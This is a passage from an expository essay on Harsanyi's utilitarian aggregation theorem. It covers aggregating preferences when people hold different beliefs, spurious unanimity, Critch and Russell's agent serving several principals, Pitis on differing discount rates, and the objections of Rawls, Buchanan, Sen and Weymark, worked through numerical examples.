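Broome's own remedy, in *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (Broome, 1987), is to interpret the theorem as a claim about people's good instead of their preferences. A person's utility then represents which prospects are better for her, and the group's utility represents which are better overall. Under the Pareto principle, a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

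Broome argues that we can't say which of two uncertain prospects is better for someone without using probabilities, and that these must be the same for everyone. Because the probabilities already agree, the theorem no longer needs the two strong assumptions. It requires only that, for each person, some event matters to her good and is neutral for everyone else's. Broome trusts the theorem in this form and restated it in 1991. *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty* (Rabinowicz 2001) discusses that version as the Interpersonal Addition Theorem, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also present Harsanyi's result in terms of value.

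This removes the conflict, but only by assuming what the Probability Agreement Theorem was supposed to establish. Suppose Ann refuses a vaccine because she thinks it has a one in ten chance of harming her, when the correct figure is one in a million. The vaccine may be better for her even though she prefers not to have it, so the revised Pareto principle gives her refusal no weight. Many people will accept that when the error is plain. It is more troubling when the evidence is unclear and reasonable people disagree, because the aggregator then needs to know which probabilities are right.

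An aggregator outside the world might be able to look up the probabilities it needs, but one inside it has only its own evidence and prior, and its estimate of what is good for Ann is one opinion among many. The repaired theorem can be true without providing a way for such an aggregator to find those probabilities.

### Pareto and the twins

The Pareto principle can apply to one person's act only if everyone has a preference about it. In the twin prisoners' dilemma, whether both twins have a preference about your act depends on what "prefer" means. In Broome's valuational sense, a person prefers whichever event would be better news, so both twins can rank your acting nice against your acting nasty. If the chance that the twins act alike is 0.9, whichever act you choose, the expected payoffs are as follows.

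| | Yours | Your twin's |
|---|---|---|
| **You act nice** | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.2 |
| **You act nasty** | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

Both of you prefer that you act nice, so the group must prefer it too. Broome thinks this is clearly the right result, even though he also thinks you ought to act nasty.

The Pareto principle applies to far fewer comparisons in the decisional sense. When you decide, you can treat your twin's acts as states of the world, but she can't treat her own acts that way when she decides. The only prospects you can both rank are therefore joint acts, such as "both nice" or "one nice and the other nasty". The principle can then rank both acting nice above both acting nasty, but it can't rank your acts by themselves. Broome concludes that the valuational sense, and with it Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, suits Harsanyi's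 theorem better.

This use of the theory brings back the problem of acts with probability zero. Jeffrey and Bolker leave such events out of a person's ranking. Broome notes that this may be harmless for one person but is a substantive assumption for a group, since everyone must leave out the same events. If you are certain that you will act nasty, your acting nice has no place in your ranking, but your twin may still think it possible and hope for it, so the group has no unanimous preference about it to respect.

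Whether you and your twin agree about your act also depends on your beliefs. Your twin wants you to act nice however alike she thinks you are, because she gets at least 5 if you do and at most 1 if you don't. But if you think there is only a one-half chance that you will both act alike, acting nice is worth 2.5 to you and acting nasty is worth 4. You and your twin then disagree about which act would be better, so the Pareto principle no longer applies to your choice.

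## Aggregating preferences when people hold different beliefs

People who live in the world they are judging learn different things about it. One may have read the forecast while another has only looked out of the window, so they can disagree about rain even if they started with the same prior. In Savage's framework, the Probability Agreement Theorem shows that a coherent group cannot satisfy the full Pareto principle when its members disagree in this way. Economists have proposed several ways to avoid this conflict, and each gives up something different.

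### How one person comes to decide for everyone

A slightly weaker Pareto principle requires only that the group find A at least as good as B whenever everyone in it does. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that a coherent group can satisfy this version only if its preferences are those of a single member, unless all the members share the same beliefs or the same utility function. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) starts from this result.

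Ann and Bob's fruit shows why, if Ann again gives rain a probability of 0.7 and Bob gives it 0.5. Let *a* be the utility the group gains when Ann gets an apple instead of a coconut, and *b* the utility it gains when Bob gets a strawberry instead of a coconut. As before, the group must share each person's indifference between a prize that depends on rain and the same prize that depends on the numbered balls. This gives one equation for each of them:

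P₀(rain) × a = 0.7a

P₀(rain) × b = 0.5b,

where P₀ is the group's probability. If neither *a* nor *b* is zero, P₀(rain) has to be both 0.7 and 0.5. The group can avoid the contradiction only by ceasing to care about one person's fruit. If *b* is zero, for example, it can adopt Ann's probability and ignore Bob. A smaller disagreement doesn't help, because 0.51 and 0.5 conflict just as much.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

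In 1997 Mongin argued that the Pareto principle is less compelling than it looks when people's beliefs differ. Two people may prefer the same act only because their disagreement about facts cancels out their disagreement about values. He called this *spurious unanimity*.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated it with two gentlemen considering a duel. Numbers from a similar example in Brandl fit the story well.

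| | His probability of winning | Utility if he wins | Utility if he loses | Expected utility of the duel | Utility of calling it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First man** | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Second man** | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The first man is indifferent and the second prefers to fight, so the full Pareto principle requires the group to prefer the duel. But each man expects to win, and at least one of them will be wrong. If they agreed that the first man's chance of winning was between 0.2 and 0.9, they would both want to call the duel off. No shared probability would make both of them willing to fight. Their utilities add up to 1 if they duel, whoever wins, and to 1.7 if they call it off.

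### Respecting agreement only where probabilities agree

In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restricted the Pareto principle to acts whose results depend only on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. If two men both want to fight a duel because each expects to win, they disagree about the probabilities, so the group doesn't have to approve of the duel. But if both prefer one bet on a fair coin to another, the group has to prefer it too.

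Under this restricted principle, a coherent group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, because events with agreed probabilities can serve as the coin flips in Harsanyi's argument. The group's probabilities must also be a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Suppose Ann gives rain, cloud and sun probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while Bob gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. They agree about cloud, so the group must also give it 0.3, and every weighted average of their beliefs does.

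When a group averages its members' probabilities, the result can depend on whether it averages before or after learning something. Suppose Ann thinks it 80 per cent likely that they live in the wet valley, where it rains on 60 per cent of days, and Bob thinks it 80 per cent likely that they live in the dry one, where it rains on 20 per cent. After a rainy day, Ann's probability of the wet valley is 0.92 and Bob's is 0.43, which average to 0.68. But if the group averages their priors to get 0.5 and then conditions on the rain, it gets 0.75. Conditioning the average gives more weight to Ann because she thought rain more likely than Bob did, while averaging after the rain gives them equal weight.

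Pivato and Tchouante describe an alternative by Franz Dietrich, who uses geometric averages. He multiplies people's probabilities, takes a root and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the valley, this gives 0.75 whether the group averages before or after the rain. But with equal weights it would raise the probability of cloud to about 0.31, although Ann and Bob both say 0.3.

People with different information can agree on a probability by coincidence. Suppose exactly one of a machine's four parts is faulty, and Ann and Bob both start with probabilities of 0.3 for each of the first three parts and 0.1 for the fourth. Ann learns that the fault is in part 1 or part 4, and Bob learns that it is in part 2 or part 4. Each now gives part 4 a probability of 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. One repair works for any of the first three parts, and another works only for the fourth. Ann and Bob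 agree that the first repair has a three-quarters chance of working, so the restricted principle requires the group to choose it. But their combined information shows that the fault is in part 4.

Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*. Pivato and Tchouante, who give an example with the same structure, point out that the aggregator has no excuse for the mistake. It must know what Ann and Bob believe to apply the restricted principle, so it can see that Ann has ruled out parts 2 and 3 and that Bob has ruled out parts 1 and 3.

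### Equal weights on a common scale

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't specify the weights, so a group could count one person's utility a hundred times as much as another's. Brandl derives a rule that does, for groups of three or more. The group's belief is the average of the beliefs of everyone who isn't indifferent between all acts, and its utility is the sum of each person's utilities, scaled so that her worst outcome is 0 and her best is 1.

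The two most important axioms are *restricted monotonicity* and *independence of redundant acts*. Restricted monotonicity applies when a person who was indifferent between all acts comes to prefer one act to another. If the group was indifferent between these two acts, it should now prefer the one she prefers, provided that her new belief agrees with the group's earlier belief about how likely each act is to produce each outcome. This makes a person's weight independent of other people's preferences. Independence of redundant acts requires the group to trade off people's expected utilities in the same way from case to case. The remaining axioms include continuity and the equal treatment of all members, and they prevent any one person from imposing her beliefs on the group.

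The duellists' utilities already run from 0 to 1. Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning, so the rule assigns a value of 1 to the duel and 1.7 to calling it off.

The common scale gives everyone's utilities the same range, however much each person has at stake, which is a substantive ethical assumption. Equal treatment also gives a meteorologist and someone who knows nothing about weather equal influence on the group's probability of rain. The rule is precise because the axioms exclude information, such as stakes and expertise, that most people would want an aggregator to use.

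The result also depends on which options set the ends of the scale. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive two rules, one that scales utilities over the options currently available and one that scales them over all possible options. Both rules are for lotteries whose probabilities everyone knows, so they don't solve the problem of differing beliefs.

They discuss a choice between two options for five children. Under option *x*, four of them get 1,001 toys and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option *y*, the fifth is cured and the other four get 1,000 toys. If each child's utility is scaled from 0 to 1 using only these two options, *x* wins by 4 to 1, because the extra toy is worth a full point to each of the four. If the scale for each of those four also includes possible outcomes in which that child dies, and the extra toy is then worth only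 0.001, *y* scores almost 5 and *x* scores 4. This favours the wider scale, although an aggregator then has to decide which outcomes count as possible.

### Digits far to the right

Pivato and Tchouante look for events whose probabilities people agree on for a better reason than shared ignorance. Suppose a pointer stops somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Ann expects high numbers, with a probability density of 2*x* at each point *x*, and Bob expects low ones, with a density of 2(1 − *x*). They disagree strongly about where the pointer will stop, but much less about the later decimal digits of its position.

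| | Ann's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| **The first digit is 0** | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| **The second digit is 0** | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| **The third digit is 0** | 0.0991 | 0.1009 |

Both columns approach one tenth, as they would for any pair of smooth densities. Henri Poincaré used this idea to explain why we can assign probabilities to a roulette wheel without understanding exactly how it behaves. Mark Machina later named it *almost-objective uncertainty*.

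Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to acts that depend on such events, and to the preferences people settle on as the acts depend on digits further and further to the right. If everyone comes to prefer one act to another in this way, the group must not come to prefer the second. Suppose that for at least one pair of lotteries, everyone strictly prefers the same one. Pivato and Tchouante prove that the group then meets this condition if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with each weight positive or zero. Complementary ignorance doesn't arise, because learning that the pointer stopped in the upper half of the scale leaves the probabilities of distant digits almost unchanged.

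The condition does not restrict what the group believes about anything else. For example, the group could give rain a probability of 0.01 even if Ann gave it 0.7 and Bob gave it 0.5. Pivato and Tchouante use a separate principle for beliefs, which applies when acts have only two possible results and everyone prefers the same result. If each person has a single set of probabilities, this principle makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of theirs, but it does not determine the group's utility.

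They separate the two principles because what a group should value is an ethical question and what it should believe is a question about evidence. I think this is right, and a good reason to adopt the first principle without the second. The second still fails in the case of the faulty machine, where Ann and Bob both want the machine to work, so following that principle leads the group to choose the wrong repair. A group that follows only the first principle can combine its members' evidence instead of averaging their opinions.

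### Groups that withhold judgment

Another approach keeps the Pareto principle but allows people and groups to leave some options unranked. In Truman Bewley's model, a person has a set of plausible probabilities and finds A at least as good as B only if A does at least as well under all of them. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group of such people can give everyone's utility a positive weight if at least one probability distribution is plausible to all of them. For example, if Ann's probability of rain ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and Bob's from 0.6 to 0.8, the group can use the range from 0.6 to 0.7. However, the group may have no view about many decisions.

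Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, finds that this solution is fragile. He allows plausibility to come in degrees by giving each distribution *p* a penalty c(*p*), which is zero for the most plausible distributions. A person finds A at least as good as B if, for every *p*, the expected utility of A plus c(*p*) is at least the expected utility of B. Nakamura proves that the Pareto principle then requires

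c₀(p) ≥ αᵢ × cᵢ(p)

for every person *i* and every *p*, where c₀ is the group's penalty and αᵢ is the person's weight. Some distribution must have a penalty of zero for the group, so it must also have a penalty of zero for everyone with a positive weight. If Ann finds only 0.60 most plausible and Bob finds only 0.61 most plausible, the group has to ignore one of them, even if each thinks the other's figure almost as plausible.

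*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* shows that spurious unanimity can also return when people have the same set of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) consider a principle that respects people's hesitation: if nobody finds A at least as good as B, the group shouldn't either. In their example, the status quo gives Ann and Bob utility 0. A reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in another, and gives Bob the reverse. Both think the first state has a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

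At a probability of 0.8 the reform is worth 10 to Ann, and at 0.2 it is worth 10 to Bob. So neither can judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, and under the principle, the group can't either. But their combined utility under the reform is −40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group can follow this principle and count more than one person's utility only if the people it counts share one precise probability distribution.

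They then apply the principle only where people agree about which results are better. For every way of choosing one belief from each person, the group's set of beliefs must now include some weighted average of the chosen beliefs. Suppose the reform gives both Ann and Bob 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so that it is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither is confident that the reform is worthwhile, but a group that used only the figure 0.8 would be. The new condition rules this out, because the group must also include a figure between Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.3, which is below 0.7.

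Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the unrestricted principle to people who know all the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. The group's set of possible utility functions must then include a weighted sum for every combination of the members' possible utility functions. This extends Harsanyi's theorem to uncertain tastes but does not resolve Mongin's problem.

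### Weights that shift with the evidence

An aggregator may also act and make observations over time. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for two or more *principals* with different utilities and beliefs. The principals choose the agent's policy before it observes anything. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges policies by her own utility and beliefs.

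Since the principals can also choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities for some initial weights w₁ and w₂. Each principal calculates her expected utility with her own probabilities. If the agent will make one observation *o* before it acts, we can split the sum into a part for each possible observation:

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] = Σ(o) (w₁P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o]).

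The policy can specify a different act for each observation, so the agent can maximize the sum by maximizing the part for each observation separately. After observing *o*, the agent should therefore set each principal's weight to her initial weight times the probability she gave to *o*. If there are several observations, it uses the probability she gave to the whole sequence, given the agent's own acts. Like an outside chooser, the agent doesn't count those acts as evidence about whose beliefs are right.

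Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights, and Ann gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.1. If it rains, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Only the ratio matters, which is 9 to 1. If it stays dry, the weights are reversed. If Ann and Bob both think tomorrow's weather is independent of today's, and each still gives rain the same probability, a second rainy day raises the ratio to 81 to 1.

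Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the principals share their beliefs. P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are then always equal, so multiplying the two terms by them doesn't change which act is best, and the weights stay at w₁ and w₂ whatever the agent observes. The theorem doesn't determine these initial weights, which the principals may have to bargain over.

### Why the loser may object

The shifting weights amount to a bet. In Critch and Russell's main example, a robot divides a cake between two people who disagree about its colour, but the example works equally well if they disagree about whether it will rain. Suppose Ann and Bob each get utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot gives the whole cake to whoever has a weight above two thirds, so Ann gets it if it rains and Bob gets it if it doesn't. Each is 90% sure of getting the cake and so expects 0.9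 × 30 = 27, whereas always splitting it would give each of them 20. No robot with fixed weights can give them both 27, because it would either split the cake or favour the same person whatever the weather.

After rain, however, Bob gets nothing, while a split would give him 20. He can admit that he was wrong about the weather and still deny that his mistake makes his interests less important. He is much like someone who learns that Omega's coin has landed tails. The policy was good by his earlier beliefs, but he now knows that he has lost by it. Critch and Russell note that such agreements will help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

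I think Bob's complaint has some force, because the agreement was spuriously unanimous. The cake yields a total of 40 if they split it and only 30 if one person gets it all. Both accepted the lower total because each expected to win, like the men before the duel. Critch and Russell keep the full Pareto principle, so their theorem requires honoring the kind of agreement that Mongin distrusted. A defender can reply that adults may bet their own cake and that overruling them is paternalistic. This reply is weaker when the stakes are medical treatment or political power instead of cake.

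The theorem avoids Mongin's conclusion by giving up part of Savage's theory. The robot places more value on Ann having the cake when it rains, but in Savage's theory the utility of an outcome can't depend on the state in which it occurs. Critch and Russell show that the robot acts like a single agent that is unsure whether it lives in a world governed by Ann's beliefs and utilities or in one governed by Bob's. The initial weights are its prior over these two worlds, and it updates them by conditioning on what it observes.

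Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and have finished learning from them. This assumption matters when people disagree because they have seen different evidence, since Bob's confidence that it will stay dry might be a good reason for Ann to doubt that it will rain. Principals who live in the agent's world can also interfere with it, for example by taking back the cake. Critch and Russell leave such cases for future work.

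In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) objects to a closely related construction. He argues that settling the principals' bets leads to socially worse results if the aggregator has better information than they do. For example, a robot that had seen a reliable forecast of rain would know that the agreement would leave Bob with nothing. Pitis suggests trying to bring the principals' probabilities together instead.

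### People who discount the future differently

Weights may need to shift even when everyone agrees on all the probabilities. Pitis considers aims with different discount rates for the future. His example is one person who cares about both work and play, but the two aims could equally belong to two people who share a robot.

A day of play brings a reward of 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work brings a reward of 0.3, and each day of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. If we add the two values, the plans compare as follows.

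| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| **Play every day** | 1.00 |
| **Work every day** | 3.00 |
| **Play today, then always work** | 3.20 |
| **Play for two days, then always work** | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the aggregator adds the values in the same way tomorrow, it will get the same table and put off work for another day. It will end up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

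To see what went wrong, let R₁ and R₂ be today's rewards, γ₁ and γ₂ the discount factors, and V₁ and V₂ the values of everything from tomorrow on. Today's total is

w₁(R₁ + γ₁V₁) + w₂(R₂ + γ₂V₂).

Today's plan therefore weights tomorrow's values by w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. If the aggregator goes back to w₁ and w₂ tomorrow, it changes the balance between the two aims unless the discount factors are equal.

Pitis proves that an aggregator can't meet five conditions at once if its rewards depend only on the current state and act. Its preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it must be indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, and its preferences today about tomorrow's acts must match the ones it will have tomorrow. It must also give everyone some weight and be able to combine any set of discount factors.

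The aggregator can succeed if its rewards also depend on the past. It only has to store one extra number for each aim, so that it can multiply the aim's weight by the aim's discount factor after every step. In the example, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the aggregator starts work as planned.

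As in the cake example, one side's weight keeps shrinking, although here nobody has made a mistake. After ten days, play has less than 0.3 per cent of the weight of work. If the two aims belong to different people, the impatient person will still want to play on the tenth day, but the aggregator will follow the balance set on the first. Pitis thinks this is a strong argument against strict consistency over long periods, since people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever. A single correct discount rate would remove the conflict, but the aggregator would then have to override people's actual rates.

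He proposes a compromise in which the aggregator moves the weights part of the way back towards their starting values at each step. In one test, the person's tastes gradually change until she values play only once every ten days. A fully consistent aggregator plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standards. An aggregator that makes a small correction at each step plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The first day's planner loses about 3 per cent, and later planners get the occasional day of play they have come to want.

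## Objections to a social planner who stands outside society

In 1953, two years before he published the aggregation theorem, Harsanyi proposed a different way to rank societies. The better society is the one an observer would rather join if she didn't know which of its members she would be and had an equal chance of being each one. Her ignorance is meant to keep her own interests out of the ranking. A government that adopts her ranking is acting as a social planner who looks at society from outside.

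### The impartial observer

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the result from two principles. The first defines the moral ranking as the ranking of a rational, sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place. The second, the *principle of acceptance*, requires the observer to take on a person's tastes along with that person's place, so when she imagines being Ann, she ranks prospects exactly as Ann does.

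Suppose again that Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. The apple has utility 0.6 for Ann, on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1, and the strawberry has utility 0.5 on Bob's own scale. The observer needs a single scale for both lives. Suppose she values having a coconut as Ann at 0.5 and a banana as Ann at 1, and having a coconut as Bob at 0 and a banana as Bob at 0.8. She then values having an apple as Ann at 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and having a strawberry as Bob at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With an even chance of living each life, she values the distribution at 0.6. The same calculation works for any other distribution of fruit, so she ranks distributions by a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

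This is an attractive model of impartiality. The observer doesn't know her own position, so she can't favour it. She also judges each life by the tastes of the person who lives it, rather than imposing her own on Ann or Bob.

Harsanyi's third argument doesn't use probabilities. The economist Marcus Fleming first developed it in 1952. Its main premise, *separability*, is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect Ann and Bob, Cat's situation makes no difference to which is better. We can take a small gain for Ann as a unit and find how much banana for Bob would be equally good. Next we find how much more would be as good again, and so on. Separability guarantees that these steps keep their value however much Cat has. We can divide everyone's holdings into such steps, and the better outcome is the one with more steps in total. This argument requires at least three people, but they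 don't have to agree about the chance of rain. Harsanyi maintained that critics could refute his case for utilitarianism only by showing that all three arguments fail.

### Rawls and the separateness of persons

A patient may reasonably accept a painful operation for years of good health, because the same person suffers and benefits. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were a single person, and so allows gains to some people to make up for losses to others who don't share in them.

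In one society of 100 people, everyone has utility 90. In another, 99 people have 92 and one has 0. The observer values the first at 90 and the second at 0.99 × 92 = 91.08, so she prefers the second. The person at 0 gets nothing from the extra 2 units that each of the others enjoys.

Rawls kept the idea of choosing behind a veil of ignorance, but his choosers represent social classes, may not use probabilities, and follow *maximin*, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. They would choose the first society. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that maximin would be absurd in ordinary life. Someone with a dull job in New York would have to turn down a wonderful job in Chicago because the plane there might crash. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find this response to maximin persuasive, but it doesn't answer the objection that led Rawls to look for an alternative.

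A more direct reply concerns what the numbers mean. On a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, these utilities imply that anyone with 90 would accept a risk of up to about 2 per cent of falling to 0 in exchange for a chance to reach 92. If that seems reckless, then 0 is too high a figure for so terrible a life, and with a lower figure the observer might reject the second society. This reply counters the suspicion that she underrates suffering. But she accepts the gamble on everyone's behalf, and the person at 0, unlike someone who takes a risk and loses, never had a chance of anything else.

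The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967, which we can illustrate with a mother who has one old car and two children. She thinks it equally good for either child to have the car, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Coherence seems to forbid this, because a lottery between two equally good options must be exactly as good as either one. A defender can reply that "my daughter won the car in a fair toss" and "I gave my daughter the car" are different outcomes. That makes the mother's preferences coherent, but the observer must then care about how people got what they have, as well as what they have.

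### Buchanan and the missing owner of the social preference

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected to the idea of a social preference. He argued that only individuals have aims and values, so anyone who calls a society rational or irrational is treating it as a being separate from its members. Majority votes can cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even when every voter's preferences are consistent. Cycling may even protect minorities, since no majority can entrench itself. Buchanan later urged economists to stop giving advice as if a benevolent despot employed them.

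Harsanyi never believed in a planner who stands outside society. He intended his Pareto condition to exclude what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". As d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, the moral observer in his theory is any individual who adopts a moral point of view, and her moral preferences are distinct from her personal ones. Bob, for instance, wants a strawberry for himself, but he can also have a view about how to share out the fruit, and the "social" preference is then his own moral preference.

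This answers the charge that nobody has the preference, but it allows people's preferences to differ. Bob might assign a value of 0.2 instead of 0.5 to being Ann and having a coconut, and so arrive at different weights from Ann's. Harsanyi thought everyone should in principle reach the same moral rule. Until they do, an official who maximizes "social utility" is acting on one citizen's moral opinion, and Buchanan can still ask what entitles her to impose it on the rest.

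### Sen and Weymark on utility and well-being

Utilitarians want to maximize the sum of well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the numbers added up in Harsanyi's theorems represent preferences between lotteries, not well-being. The theorems don't imply that these numbers are proportional to how well off people are.

Suppose we can measure well-being directly, and everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. In one society, two people each have 5 units of well-being. In another, the first has 10 and the second has none. Total well-being is the same in both, but the utilities sum to about 4.47 in the equal society and 3.16 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal society higher. A planner who uses it is a *prioritarian*, who gives more weight to a gain in well-being the worse off its recipient is.

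The same square root describes each person's attitude to risk. Someone with this utility function prefers 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing, since the square root of 5 (2.24) is more than half the square root of 10 (1.58). Harsanyi's theorem therefore implies that if it is right for a person to be cautious with her own well-being, it is right for a planner to care about inequality. To reach utilitarianism, we also need what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, the premise that it is correct to be neutral towards risks to well-being. He admits that it looks implausible at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have.

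Harsanyi's defenders reply that the objection assumes too much about well-being. In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) argues that "amount of well-being" never had a precise quantitative meaning that utility could fail to match. She compares it to the size of a cube. Doubling the length of the sides gives four times the surface area and eight times the volume, and the meaning of "size" doesn't determine which measure to use. If "amount of well-being" is indeterminate in the same way, we may adopt the scale that preferences under risk provide, and on that scale utilitarianism is true.

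Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that there are rival scales. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in full health. This assumes that well-being adds up over time, so that a tenth good year is worth as much as the first. Another method counts the smallest differences in pleasure that someone can notice, which gives extra weight to sensitive people. Every method relies on some such assumption, so the lottery scale is no worse than its competitors. But if we choose the scale that makes utilitarianism true, we can't cite the result as evidence against someone who prefers another scale and favours equality.

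### The weights that the theorem leaves open

Neither of Harsanyi's theorems determines the weights. The observer gave a full step on Bob's scale more weight than a full step on Ann's because the observer had already compared a coconut in Ann's life with one in Bob's. Sen added that if the weights can change whenever people's utility functions do, the formula isn't really a utilitarian rule.

D'Aspremont and Mongin answer him by considering many possible utility functions at once and adding an *anonymity* axiom, under which it makes no difference who has which utility. If utilities of 3 for Ann and 7 for Bob are always as good as 7 for Ann and 3 for Bob, the weights on their utilities must be equal. But doubling all of Ann's utilities doubles her influence on the sum without changing her preferences, so the axiom helps only if someone has already put Ann's and Bob's utilities on a common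 scale.

Three well-known methods use only preferences, either to construct such a scale or to do without one. Suppose Ann and Bob are planning a holiday together. They can decide by lot, and they will stay at home if they can't agree. The table's second and third columns show their utilities, and the remaining columns show how each method scores the options.

| | Ann | Bob | Range (sum) | Variance (sum) | Nash (product) |
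|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay at home** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mountains** | 10 | 5 | **1.50** | 4.13 | 50 |
| **Coast** | 4 | 10 | 1.40 | **4.18** | 40 |
| **Rome** | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 0 |
| **Vienna** | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 0 |
| **Mountains with probability 2/3, otherwise coast** | 8 | 6.67 | 1.47 | 4.15 | **53.3** |

*Range scaling*, which Brandl's rule also uses, sets each person's worst option at 0 and her best at 1. Here that means we divide every utility by 10, and the mountains win. This method would suit a committee that wants a rule it can explain in a sentence and thinks getting one's best option should count the same for everyone. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that it is the only way to compare people if utility measures nothing but strength of preference. Sen thought its apparent fairness was deceptive. We could just as well set everyone's worst option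 at 0 and make her utilities add up to 1, and that rule also treats people equally.

*Variance scaling* gives everyone's utilities the same spread across the five pure options. We divide Ann's utilities by their standard deviation, 3.92, and Bob's by theirs, 3.16. Bob's spread is smaller because he is lukewarm about three of the five options, so his strong liking for the coast counts for more after scaling, and the coast wins. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively defends this method as the best way to give everyone an "equal say". The paper is mainly about the similar problem of weighing rival moral theories, but it extends its argument to people.

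Someone who wants equal influence for every voter might accept this, but she has to decide what counts as a separate option. If we remove Vienna from the list, the standard deviations become 4.09 and 3.54, and the mountains win, even though nobody was going to choose Vienna and both people rated it exactly the same as Rome.

She might try to avoid this by rescaling for each decision separately, using only the available options, but *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that any such method can make the group's preferences cyclic. With only two options, range scaling gives one point to each person's favourite, which is majority voting. Suppose Ann ranks mountains above coast above Rome, Bob ranks coast above Rome above mountains, and Cat ranks Rome above mountains above coast. Two of the three then prefer the mountains to the coast, two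 prefer the coast to Rome, and two prefer Rome to the mountains. The alternative is to fix the scales once, over all the decisions the group might face.

In *Nash bargaining*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, we measure each person's gain over what happens if people fail to agree, then choose the option with the largest product of gains. Doubling Ann's utilities doubles every product, so the same option wins and we don't need a common scale. Here, the lottery wins. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classifies Nash's method as a *collective* normalization because each person's weight can depend on everyone else's utilities. With weights of 5 for Ann and 6 for Bob, the mountains, the coast and every lottery between them score 80, and the product of gains selects one of these tied lotteries.

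Under Nash's rule, a group can strictly prefer a lottery to both of the options in it. A coherent group could never do this, so the rule gives up one of Harsanyi's assumptions. The mother with the car might see that as an advantage. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) presents multiplying utilities as a contractualist alternative to adding them, and objects that researchers in many fields treat adding as the obvious, neutral choice.

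People who could actually walk away from a deal have reason to accept Nash's method, but it also favors whoever would lose least by walking away. If Ann could have a holiday worth 6 on her own while Bob still had to stay at home, Nash's method would choose the mountains for certain. A critic who cares about need will reject all three methods. If Ann is exhausted and Bob has just come back from a month at sea, her need for a holiday matters more, but neither person's preferences reflect this.

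### The aggregator as a coalition

Demski suggests viewing utilitarianism as the natural endpoint of people forming coalitions that benefit their members. The aggregator is then an agreement among those people, so no one has to stand outside society. This answers Buchanan better than Harsanyi's own reply does, because the group's ranking gets its authority from members who joined for their own reasons.

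It also means that the members' incentives must not undermine the weights. Suppose Ann and Bob form a coalition that maximizes the average of their (suitably scaled) utilities. Cat joins later, and the coalition averages its utility with hers. This gives her half the weight and leaves Ann and Bob with a quarter each, so everyone would like to join last. Averaging all the members' individual utilities again each time someone joins solves this by giving each of the three a third.

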